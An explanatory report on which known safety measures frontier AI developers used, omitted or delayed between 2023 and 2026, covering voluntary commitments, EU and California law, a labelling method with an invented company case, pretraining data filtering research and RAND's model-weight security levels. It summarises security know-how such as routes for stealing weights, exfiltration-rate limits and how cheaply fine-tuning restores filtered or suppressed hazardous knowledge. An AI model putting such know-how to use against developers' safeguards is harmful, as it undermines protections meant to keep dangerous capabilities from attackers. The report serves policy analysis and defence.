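# Known safety measures that frontier AI developers left unused or delayed, 2023 to 2026

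## How to tell whether a known safety measure was left unused

Frontier developers are companies that build artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Safety measures available to these companies between 2023 and 2026 included removing hazardous documents from training data, protecting finished models from theft, testing models for dangerous abilities before release and publishing the results. Governments and outside researchers recommended such measures, and the companies promised many of them in writing. Critics say developers repeatedly omitted measures, cut them short or adopted them late. Developers accept some of these charges and dispute others.

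Most of the disputes are about details such as the date of a release, the wording of a promise, or which version of a model someone tested. It helps to know how a model is made before asking which safety measures its developer skipped.

### How a model reaches the public

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, divides the work into six stages and notes that they overlap in practice.

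Developers begin by collecting and cleaning training data, much of it from the internet. Pretraining data filtering, done at this stage, removes hazardous documents from the text a model first learns from. During pretraining, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The result is a base model, which is made up of learned numbers called model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, so the weights are worth stealing from this stage on.

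In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples, reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones. They alternate this with tests until the results satisfy them. This produces a series of versions, with no finished model until very late, so a test of January's version is weaker evidence about the version that customers get in March.

Engineers then connect the model to a chat interface, web access and other software. They may add a classifier, a smaller model that screens documents, requests or answers for hazardous content. The developer's own staff can start using the system at this stage or earlier, which is called internal deployment if it happens before or without public release. To release the model, a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and give customers access over the internet. Or it can publish an open-weight model, whose weights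 anyone can download, but it cannot undo that release. Monitoring and updates continue after release.

When a developer releases a model, it normally also publishes a system card (Google calls it a model card), which reports the model's safety tests and protections. The card usually centers on dangerous-capability tests, which check whether the model could materially help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or act harmfully by itself. Outsiders see almost nothing of the earlier stages except through this document, which is why many of the disputes begin with it.

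### Four questions, in order

*Did the field know the measure at the time, and was it technically ready?* A sensible test of readiness is whether somebody had already described how to carry out the measure and had done it on a model of roughly comparable size. An idea that had only worked on a toy model fails that test. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of part of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, defines two useful terms. "Best practice" is what the providers of the most advanced models accept among themselves as the best way to assess and reduce risk at a given moment. "State of the art" is the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. A developer has little excuse for skipping a best practice but may have had a decent reason for skipping a measure at the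 state of the art, although companies that sign the code recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art.

*Had anyone recommended, promised or required the measure for this kind of model?* A recommendation from outsiders shows only that the developer could have known about the measure, while a promise shows that it did know and agreed to it. The kind of model matters because each recommendation, promise or requirement has its own scope, and the scopes differ more than one would guess.

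*What did the developer do, and when?* The judge needs the dates on which the measure was due, the developer applied it, and the developer released the model. The answer should also state the model's version.

The strongest evidence about whether a developer used a safety measure is a company document, especially one that records something unflattering. A statement by a named person comes next. An anonymous report can be true and important, but it remains an allegation by the outlet that published it until other evidence supports it. Silence is the weakest evidence and supports very little. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a July 2024 news article, contains examples of every kind except a company document. In it, a Meta spokesperson answers a question about tests, a named independent researcher criticises the companies' programmes, and an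 unnamed OpenAI whistleblower, speaking to the Washington Post, describes rushed testing of GPT-4o.

Since January 2026, Californian law has prohibited large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their own safety policies, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Company documents therefore deserve somewhat more trust than before, at least when they come from these developers.

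### What developers had promised or owed, by date

Five baselines come up again and again.

- **July 2023, the White House commitments.** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary promises, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out. They would red-team major new models, meaning that insiders and outside experts would try to draw harmful behaviour out of them, with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks and to self-replication. They would restrict access to unreleased weights to staff who need it, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish a report on every significant new release. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced.
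- **May 2024, the Seoul commitments.** Sixteen organisations, now including xAI, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. Signatories would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. If they could not bring a model's risks below those thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it at all. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
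- **Developers' own safety frameworks.** A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which protections. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the versions of that autumn: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 (April), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September), Meta's Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August). Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.
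- **August 2025, the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.** Providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers. These duties stand in Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Those who sign its safety chapter must have a framework in place two weeks before a model goes on the European market. They must also give a full report on the model to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor, by the time it does.
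- **January 2026, California's SB 53.** Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January. Large developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Before or at release they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and a system card will do for this. The statute is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and penalties run up to $1 million per violation, as Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, explain for the law firm Skadden's clients.

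A claim that a company "broke its commitments" can be checked only if it names the commitment and the model, because commitments and laws differ in which models they cover. Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful" than any on the market at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, they exclude a new model that merely equalled GPT-4. The Seoul commitments would include that model, because they cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. California's threshold is 10^26 operations in training, with heavier duties for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The European presumption starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure.

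SB 53 also changes the legal status of the frameworks. Until the end of 2025 they were mostly voluntary commitments, but now a large developer that departs from its own framework may be breaking California law. The company still chooses much of the content, though, and it may change the framework if it publishes the new text with a justification within 30 days. A developer that promises little can comply more easily, so compliance with its own framework is limited evidence that it used known safety measures.

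### Five labels

Once the questions have answers, a case takes one of five labels.

- **Unused:** the developer never applied the measure.
- **Partial:** it applied the measure in part, for instance to an earlier version of the model or to only some of the risks.
- **Late:** it applied the measure after the date on which it was due.
- **Withdrawn:** it promised the measure and then dropped the promise.
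- **Undisclosed:** public evidence does not allow a judgment.

Each label applies to one measure on one model at one time, not to the company as a whole. Unlike the other four labels, "undisclosed" means that the evidence does not establish what the developer did. If new facts emerge, an undisclosed case may be moved to one of the other four labels or found not to be a lapse.

A measure can be called late only if it had a due date, and some promises never had one. The White House commitments set no deadline for the public report on a new model, though the Seoul promise of a framework did have one. The European duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that signatories may need some time to carry out the code fully, and gives the cybersecurity measures as an example. The Commission's enforcement powers begin only on 2 August 2026, according to the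 Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It is therefore hard to call a signatory late if its cybersecurity defences were incomplete in September 2025.

"Partial" is the most disputed verdict, because a developer can meet the wording of a promise while doing little. The companies had promised the White House "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed developers' safety efforts, told Transformer that even a bounty excluding many problems with the models arguably satisfies that wording. The programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get around a model's safeguards. It is best to record both that the companies technically kept the promise and that they applied the measure in part.

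### An invented case

Suppose a California company, Corvane, has revenue of $2 billion and has signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code. In its safety framework of 3 February 2025, Corvane promises that third-party testers (outside bodies that test a model with the developer's permission) will check the final version of every flagship model for help with biological weapons before release. It also promises to publish a system card for each flagship model on the day of its release.

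Corvane prepares the training data for its next flagship, Corvane 4, in the summer of 2025, and the training run exceeds 10^26 operations. Staff start using the model on 12 January 2026. On 2 March the company releases it to customers with a blog post that mentions "extensive safety testing" but doesn't link to a card. Corvane publishes the card on 30 March. According to the card, the outside testers examined a version from January. The card doesn't mention data filtering. On 20 April Corvane revises its framework, drops the promise to have outsiders test final versions, and explains why. In May a newspaper quotes an unnamed former employee who claims the outside testers had only four days. In June a university group publishes a new kind of test that uncovers abilities the older tests missed.

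The system card's delay is easy to establish. Corvane had promised to publish the card on release day, SB 53 required its contents to be published by then, and two dated web pages show that it came out 28 days after the release.

Corvane had also promised outside testing of the final version. Its own card shows that the testers had an earlier version, so the label is "partial", and the evidence is of the best kind. The claim that the test lasted four days rests on one unnamed source, and the framework set no minimum length. A fair account attributes that claim to the newspaper and does not change the label because of it. Corvane withdrew the promise from 20 April and gave its reasons in public, as the Seoul signatories agreed to do when their approach changes and as Californian law requires. The later withdrawal does not excuse Corvane's failure to keep the promise fully in March.

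Corvane never promised data filtering and the card does not mention it, so the case is undisclosed. Suppose that in July the head of Corvane's data team states at a conference, under her own name, that the team did not filter. The label can then change to unused, provided that somebody had recommended filtering for such models and that the method was ready by the summer of 2025, when the team prepared the data. A method that became ready only in March 2026 would not count, because filtering would by then have required training the model again.

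The weeks of internal use from 12 January look like the most serious gap, but they are also the hardest to judge. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so Corvane did not have to publish a report in January. It did have to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but those are confidential and the state's public-records law does not cover them. Corvane may have taken every safety measure or none during those weeks, so the finding is "undisclosed".

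The June test gets no label at all. It did not exist in March.

### Hindsight and silence

Corvane can't be blamed for not using a test that the dates clearly show did not exist yet. Real cases are harder to judge, because standards harden gradually and people forget how recently they did. In 2023 the companies and the White House described red-teaming as "an open area of scientific inquiry". In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI, Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies' commitments did not settle how red-team results should affect the decision to release a model, whether outside experts would see the version about to be released, or when a company should publish its weights. A developer that had outsiders test an early version in late 2023 may have acted unwisely, but it did not break its red-teaming commitment by doing so.

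The EU code is now the standard most likely to be wrongly applied to earlier releases, because it is so detailed. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". If that was true when the code came out in July 2025, the code cannot be used to judge a release from two years earlier.

Documents from the time are as useful for checking a claim that nobody could have known about a measure as they are for avoiding hindsight. For example, the White House commitments mention the capacity of models to copy themselves, so a company that signed them in July 2023 cannot credibly claim a year later that it had never heard of testing for it.

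A company's silence about a test can be misleading, as the case of self-replication shows. In July 2024 Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication. Meta's spokesperson replied that the company ran no specific test for it but did assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could count as a precursor. That statement supports the label "partial" for Meta, if the testing promise covered its models in the first place. The article gives no reply from Microsoft, so the right label there is "undisclosed," because "do not appear to test" means only that an outsider looked and found nothing.

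If a developer's public documents don't mention a safety measure, the suspicion that it went unused may quite often be correct. But the developer may have used it without the public seeing the evidence, because the rules keep much of that evidence private. Under the EU code, the AI Office receives the full report on a model, without redactions unless national security law demands them. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. Signatories may submit the full report up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office thinks they are acting in good faith and has an interim report. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details, though they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years. The Seoul signatories reserved a similar exception for sensitive commercial information. Secrecy is easiest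 to justify for the security of model weights, since a full public description of the defences would help a thief.

A missing signature on a code of practice does not by itself show that a developer left a safety measure unused. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, with xAI signing only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet the same legal duties and show the Commission by other means that it does.

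When the safety measure is publication itself, silence is enough to show that it was left unused. Anyone can see that a developer released a model without a system card, though the missing card doesn't show whether the developer ran the tests. A detailed card that lists a dozen tests but omits an obvious one is more suspicious, and a judge may fairly say so, but the missing test stays labeled "undisclosed" until a document or a named person establishes whether it was run. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained to Transformer in 2024 about companies that claimed thorough red-teaming, saying that "we don't actually know the results" or exactly what they were testing for.

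## Filtering hazardous material out of training data

A model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, so a developer's earliest chance to keep it from learning how to make a virus more dangerous is to leave the relevant documents out of the training data. Developers can instead suppress dangerous knowledge after the model has learned it, either by training the model to refuse or by using "unlearning" methods, which adjust a finished model so that it does badly on chosen topics. Both approaches tend to leave the knowledge recoverable from the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few hundred steps of further training, known as fine-tuning, consistently undo such suppression. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune.

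*Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the fullest public account of how to build a filter. This section therefore uses its design to explain the procedure.

### How to build a filter

The developer first chooses the hazardous topics and collects examples of them. O'Brien and colleagues chose biology that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. They tested knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on topics such as dual-use virology. They had 24,453 papers on hazardous biology and 66,360 on ordinary biology as examples for a filter to separate the two.

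The team next screened every document against a blocklist of technical terms, which a language model had extracted from the hazardous papers. A pretraining dataset holds hundreds of millions of documents, too many for even a small model to read at a reasonable price, so ordinary processors did the search. Only documents with at least two of the terms, 8.42% of the pretraining data, counted as suspicious.

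A blocklist can't distinguish instructions for making a pathogen from a news story that mentions one, so the documents it flags go to a classifier. The team trained this classifier, a small text model called ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 labelled examples. Because most of the expert labels were on scientific papers, the team had a language model rewrite some papers as lectures, exams and articles, hoping the classifier would recognise the same facts in other forms.

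The classifier scores each document, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text. When O'Brien and colleagues raised their threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5, the share of documents removed from the last phase of pretraining fell from 4.96% to 2.02%.

The team replaced some of the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science in the data roughly constant. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents, because a useful document may contain only one hazardous passage.

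Finally, the developer pretrains the model on the remaining data and tests it for hazardous knowledge, preferably against a twin trained on unfiltered data. The test should be hard to pass by guessing from the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a cloze format, which never shows the choices together.

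### What *Deep Ignorance* found

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (learned numbers), on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens, used in a final phase called annealing, came from more instructive and specialised text. The "strong" filter used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in annealing. The "weak" filter was identical in the main phase but added the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

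| Test (pure guessing scores 25% on the first two) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored at about chance on the cloze test. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, so some relevant knowledge or skill survived. Filtering barely changed general ability. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the model trained with the strong filter scored 1.7 points lower than the unfiltered model, and the one trained with the weak filter scored almost the same.

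General tests are a poor measure of how much filtering would harm legitimate biologists' work. Rathi and Radford filtered out medical material as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and saw a slight drop in biology performance and none in more distant subjects. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also removed medical documents in *DETER*, and the performance of their largest model, which had about a billion parameters, fell about a third as much on biology questions as on medical ones. The objection that filtering harms legitimate science is therefore correct, at least in subjects close to the filtered topic.

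A developer that keeps its weights private can limit the harm that filtering does to legitimate users. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. They expect that the developer could produce the complete model fairly efficiently by training the filtered one on the missing material. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put knowledge of each hazardous subject into a removable part of a single model. With five access profiles, this took a fifth of the computing power needed to train five filtered models. They concede that it would add complexity "that frontier AI developers may prefer to avoid". With a filtered open-weight model, a biologist who needs the missing virology has to train it back in, as an attacker would.

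O'Brien and colleagues tested how hard it is to restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning their models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best post-training methods. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also failed to restore the knowledge, although it quickly broke the post-training protection.

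O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable data. Getting that data may be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

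Filtering was less effective in other experiments. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered billion-parameter model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after only 100,000 tokens of medical text. They measured how well the model predicts such text, an ability that is probably easier to recover than answering hard questions correctly. Even so, their result is a reason not to treat the 300 million tokens as a general property of filtered models. Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data of protein sequence models, then restored the lost ability for about $80 of chip time. Filtering seems to stop an amateur who has no dataset, but not a competent laboratory.

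Filtering also does little once someone gives the model the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given each paper's abstract. "Circuit breaking", a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, made the models fail even with the abstract, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text beat every defence. They argue that if a search tool can find the passage, so can a person, and the model then adds little. This argument is persuasive for a single fact, but less so for a model that can gather forty papers and work out a procedure from them. Filtering therefore doesn't replace the classifiers that developers run on live products.

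### A worked cost calculation

O'Brien and colleagues measured computing work in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Training one model took 8.32 × 6.86 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens, or about 3.14 × 10^22 operations. Their most expensive filter applied both stages to all the training data. Its costs were:

- 1.78 × 10^20 operations for the large models that generated and labelled examples,
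- 0.06 × 10^20 for training the classifier,
- 0.77 × 10^20 for running it on the flagged documents.

The paper reports a total of 2.62 × 10^20 operations, or 0.83% of the training run's compute. This total includes the classifier, which the strong filter in the table skipped, so it doesn't apply to that filter.

About 70% of the filter's total compute goes to preparation, which a developer does once, whatever the size of the model. The rest grows with the number of documents but not with the number of parameters. California's threshold for a frontier model is a training run of 10^26 operations. If a run of that size used 15 trillion tokens of text, running the same classifier would take 27 times as much compute as in the study, and the filter would account for roughly 0.002% of training compute.

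Counting operations understates the cost, however, because chips cost money even when idle. The filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $11,500 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. At their assumed chip speed, training the model would take about 26,000 chip-hours, so filtering cost about a tenth as much as training. For the frontier run, the same method gives around $310,000 for filtering and $330 million for training, or 0.1%. These are rough extrapolations, and a developer with a much larger classifier would pay more. Even if filtering took a hundred times as many operations, it would use only about 0.2% as many as the training run.

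Labeling, testing and side effects are larger burdens. Experts have to define and label the hazardous material in every field the developer wants to cover. A proper test needs a comparison model trained on unfiltered data, which means a second training run, although a small one is enough. Filtering may also harm the product in unexpected ways. Rathi and Radford took a model trained on data with whole documents filtered out and trained it to refuse medical questions. It refused harmless questions nearly as often. A model trained on data with only individual tokens filtered out did not have this problem.

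Data filters are also harder to add late than product classifiers. A developer that forgets a classifier can add one the following week, but a filter added after training in practice protects only the next model.

### Anthropic's experiment and the doubt about scale

Anthropic reported its own experiment in August 2025, the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of classifier for finding information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ranged from a simple search for dangerous names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model of the time, with written instructions on what to flag. Sonnet was the most accurate on test documents but too expensive to run on the whole dataset. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, was nearly as accurate.

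The team then tried the small model with Sonnet as a second check. The resulting filter slightly increased hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it. Chen and colleagues suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages. A developer that reports only its classifier's accuracy has therefore not shown that its filter works.

Filtering with the small classifier alone cut accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model's lead over chance shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Anthropic summarizes this as a 33% reduction, which is correct but sounds larger than 2.9 points. The team found no significant loss in ordinary chemistry and biology, code or prose. Chen and colleagues describe the model's size only as "medium" and leave resistance to fine-tuning to future work.

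Frontier models are far larger than the models in these published tests, except perhaps Anthropic's test model, whose size is not public. The follow-up studies of 2026 did not exceed the 6.9 billion parameters of *Deep Ignorance*, but they show filtering becoming more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, an unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 of the computing power to match the medical ability of a model trained with filtered tokens, and about 1/30 to match one trained with filtered documents. Roland and colleagues tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models kept widening on the removed subjects while staying small on the rest. They ran each of their largest models only once and state that they have not verified the trend at frontier scale.

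Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model can learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that slip through, or from a handful of examples supplied by a search tool. Missing labels are a more immediate problem. When Roland and colleagues left half of the data unlabelled, filtering lost most of its effect, and the model did as well on the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. Web data is messy and multilingual, and no developer can label all of it correctly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls filtering an effective mitigation against some undesired capabilities, but lists cost, errors and damage to dataset quality as difficulties.

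The doubt about scale is legitimate, and it is a good reason not to rely on the filter alone. But it is a weak reason not to filter at all, because no published results suggest that a filter makes a large model more dangerous, and filtering becomes more cost-effective as models grow.

### What developers have disclosed about released models

OpenAI was unusually specific about data filtering for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to the model card, it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, its flagship model of 2024. OpenAI therefore did use this measure, but it has not disclosed how well the filter works. Before release, it tested what a hostile fine-tuner could get out of gpt-oss, but a test of the finished model doesn't show how much of the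 result is due to the filter.

If the GPT-4o detail is accurate, a leading company had filtered a flagship model's training data for such hazards about a year before *Deep Ignorance* appeared. In that case, a competitor preparing data in 2025 could still say that nobody had published proof of the method at that scale, but it could hardly call the idea untried.

There is less evidence about the other large developers. O'Brien and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all publicly mentioned filtering harmful content. As of August 2025, none had given precise details of what it removed, how, how much, or how it checked the result. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories do "basic data filtering" for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The material removed by such filtering could be anything from pornography to pathogen research.

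The evidence about Google comes largely from the report for Gemma 3, an open-weight model, and the evidence about Meta from its paper on the open-weight Llama 3 and a document from 2025. Both companies seem to have filtered something, but this evidence does not show whether they removed biological, chemical or cyber hazards, or how thoroughly. The same is unclear for Anthropic's released models. O'Brien and colleagues count the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 among the documents that mention filtering, but Chen and colleagues do not state whether any Claude model on the market uses the filter from their experiment. The experiment's success shows that Anthropic knew how to filter hazardous material by August 2025, but not whether it did so in a product.

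The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a rare case of a developer documenting a gap in its own filtering. It describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the training data for Beam, a language model, but leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training runs. Because the team had not yet built detection for specific dangers, the filtering is best labelled "partial".

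None of these research papers names xAI, Mistral or the Chinese open-weight developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI among its examples of companies that filter. Because the papers give examples rather than survey the industry, these omissions don't show that the companies have said nothing about filtering, let alone that they don't filter. The companies remain unlabeled in this report until someone has read through their model cards.

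Specialised biology models have a clearer record. Maiwald and colleagues report that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins and measured how much ability the model lost on such proteins. Both are open-weight models, so the developers could name the excluded category without helping an attacker much.

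*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, points out that data filtering can also be used to selectively suppress any information that whoever uses it dislikes. Outsiders can't rule that out unless the developer at least names the topics it removed, which is another reason to want such disclosure.

Outsiders can partly check whether hazardous material was filtered out of an open-weight model's training data. They can fine-tune the model on harmless text to remove its refusals, then test it, without search access, on hazardous-knowledge questions. A high score would show that any filter was weak or missing, but a low score is harder to interpret because a small or poorly trained model would also do badly. Refusals and product classifiers hide most of a closed model's hazardous knowledge, so only its developer can show whether a filter worked.

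## Securing model weights against theft

Most protections for a finished model, such as classifiers and monitoring, work only while no one else has the weights. Filtering the training data still helps after a theft, because a stolen copy also lacks any knowledge the model never learned.

Stealing a model is far cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief needs the model's architecture as well as its weights, but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023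 and a Mistral model in 2024.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights. Many are ordinary, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password, attacking software that nobody has updated, or finding a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. A few are specific to AI, such as writing a prompt that makes the system run the attacker's code. Others include bribing staff, planting a job candidate, picking up a computer's electromagnetic emissions, and seizing the building by force. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere, and some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

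The experts then estimated how feasible each method is for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. RAND's five security levels correspond to these classes, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
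|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, access logs, two-factor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; physical login keys; testing by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists, the company's own staff | A few central copies; no direct reading of the weights; background checks; two independent layers of defence |
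| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; no phones nearby; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if all the others fail.

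A developer's security level depends on its weakest protection, because a thief will take a spare copy left on a weak server even if everything else is encrypted and guarded. RAND describes its lists of measures as a rough calibration, not a pass-or-fail standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Auditors could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a company has reached SL4.

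### Access to the weights, from SL2 to SL4

Under the White House commitments, only staff who need unreleased weights may access them. At RAND's SL2, that group can include the whole team that develops the model. Its members log in with a physical security key, either from inside the company's network or through an encrypted connection to it, and use the key again after a short interval, such as 60 seconds. The system records every session. Researchers may copy the weights to another company server if the same rules cover the copy. These controls are a minor inconvenience and could satisfy the White House commitment, although RAND does not expect SL2 to stop a dishonest employee.

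At SL3 even authorised staff can't read the weights directly. They have three alternatives:

- They can use a fixed set of functions that the security team has checked, for example one that accepts text and returns the model's answer.
- They can run any code they like on a server that lets very little data out.
- They can work freely on computers cut off from every network, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

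RAND suggests allowing 100 people to use the restricted server, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve a full copy. Any change to sensitive code needs two approvals and a security review, which may cause a significant delay.

Limiting outgoing data works because frontier models are so large. In one of RAND's examples, the server releases 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, a thief would need about 285 years to extract a one-terabyte model. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size, since a compressed or partial copy could still be dangerous. Extracting a tenth would take more than 28 years. A looser variant allows each approved researcher a gigabyte of output a month and caps the number of accounts at, say, 50. One dishonest researcher would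 need over eight years to extract the useful tenth, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. Readers therefore learn little from an announced output limit unless the developer gives the total for all users.

SL3 also begins to interfere with research, including some safety research. Many existing tools break its rules because they give users full access to the weights. These include popular software for debugging and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The security team should have at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger. At a company of 3,000, that means 150 people.

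At SL4, the weights sit on physically separate equipment, which can be one machine or an entire data centre, and hardware restricts everything that leaves it. RAND's example is a yearly limit of 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes (roughly 270 words of plain text) a second. One machine might manage with that, but a data centre serving the public could not. RAND says the right threshold needs more research. Its experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that legitimate users would hardly notice, while others called them ineffective and very damaging to normal work.

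Other SL4 rules require staff to leave phones and laptops outside, and delay changes to the access software by at least 24 hours so that several people have a chance to spot a malicious one. Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the security review, so the developer would have to put great effort into securing them or write its own. RAND also suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the storage requirements.

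The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces ease the conflict, since researchers who can do their work through a safe interface don't need the weights themselves. That is sensible, but it depends on someone building those interfaces. A developer can reasonably argue against applying SL4 to every model it makes, but it has hardly any argument against SL2, which consists mostly of established good practice.

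### Which level for which capability

RAND describes the security a company would need to stop a given attacker. It does not say which models should have that protection, so each developer has decided for itself, and their security levels differ even for models that pose similar dangers.

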